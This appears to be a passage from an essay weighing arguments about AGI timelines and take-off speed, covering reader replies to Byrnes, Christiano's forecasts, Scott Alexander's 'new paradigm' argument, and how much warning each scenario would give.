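The same disagreement appears in the replies to Byrnes. One reader argues that early versions of a brain-like algorithm would be inefficient, but that someone would run them anyway on a very large cluster. A company would therefore have a system that automated big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change even more gradual.

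Another reader adds that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore contain something like twenty innovations, and researchers who had found only some of them would already have a weaker AGI. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the pieces would be worse than a language model, so nobody would find it impressive. A third reader supports him with the example of a steam engine. Engineers developed it through cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

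Go gives a rough idea of how much more computing power an AI might need to cross the human range. The first of these readers estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best player. If developers had to wait for clusters to grow that much, and clusters grew 2.5 times a year, the wait would be about four to six years. But if the first skilled version used only a small part of an existing cluster, they could use the rest immediately. A large stock of spare chips therefore speeds up a take-off most when the new method is already fairly efficient by the time people notice it.

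### Whether Christiano's 2026 forecast fits his argument

Christiano now gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers don't slow down. That could easily be a fast take-off by his 2018 test, under which a take-off is fast if world output doubles in one year before it has doubled over a four-year period. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output in the following year, no four-year doubling could have come first.

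This is a smaller reversal than it sounds. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano already gave a fast take-off about a one-in-three chance when he was the leading defender of the gradual view. Superintelligence might also need several years to build enough factories and power stations to double the world's output, so a four-year doubling could still come before a one-year doubling.

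The reasoning behind Christiano's 2018 argument has held up better than the test. Less capable automated researchers did come first, and companies put them to work at once. But Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that economic output would stay close to its trend even as AI improved, because regulation and slow adoption would keep new technology from changing the economy quickly. So far, AI has developed much as Christiano expected, with little effect visible in the growth figures, as Yudkowsky expected.

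### Whether a new paradigm would buy much time

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues in "New Paradigms Won't Save You" that people shouldn't take much comfort from the idea that AGI needs a new approach. The leading laboratories are mostly content to scale up their current approach. If that stopped working, they could all start looking for a new one at once, with far more researchers and money than the field has ever devoted to that search.

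This is a good reply to anyone who expects a long wait because few people are looking today, but it is weaker against the claim that the missing idea is hard to find. Byrnes, who agrees that a new method is coming, gives the example of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize. He isn't sure that billions of dollars would have solved it, and he notes that a proof can be simple in hindsight and still take a very long time to find. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion points out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for generations without finding its central algorithm, if it has one. On this view, impressive language models don't show that the field is one insight away from AGI.

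A reply in the same discussion points to the falling cost of experiments. The writer estimates that a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030, so many more people will soon be able to test ideas at that scale. But the writer doesn't think this alone justifies more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years. Another reader asks why a lifetime should be the right comparison when evolution used vastly more computation to produce the brain.

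Alexander's argument also depends on continued funding. If current methods stalled badly, investors might leave, and laboratories would have to cut research just when they needed new ideas. The chips would remain, though, and might become cheap to rent. AGI would then arrive later, but the take-off could be faster once somebody found the right method.

If the laboratories kept their funding and found the method themselves, companies with the world's largest computing clusters would have it from the start. So Alexander's argument is mainly about when AGI will arrive, but it also gives a reason to doubt that a later AGI would mean a slower take-off.

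### What each combination means for warning time

If AGI came early and take-off were fast, people would have little time to act either before or after AGI arrived. But they would at least know which systems and companies to watch, because the systems would be developed from ones that outsiders can already test, and only a few companies would have enough chips to build them.

An early AGI with a slow take-off would leave little time before the first big changes but several years to watch them unfold. In Davidson's model, for example, about four years pass between AI that can do a fifth of human work and AI that is significantly superhuman. A late AGI with a slow take-off would leave the most time, with decades before AGI and years of visible change afterwards.

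A late AGI with a fast take-off would have the most misleading timetable, because people might wait twenty years and then have less than two between the first impressive result and superintelligence. If Byrnes is right, most of what they had learned from studying language models would be about a different kind of system from the one that became AGI, and tens of thousands of groups would be able to build the new kind. Years of false alarms might also have made people slower to believe a correct warning.

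Economic statistics would give little warning of any fast take-off. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI can improve steadily and still have little effect on total output until shortly before it dominates the economy. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. World output would grow by 3.4% in the first year, 5% in the second, 12% in the third and 44% in the fourth, then more than double in the fifth. Growth would not be clearly abnormal until the third year, about two years before the economy doubled.
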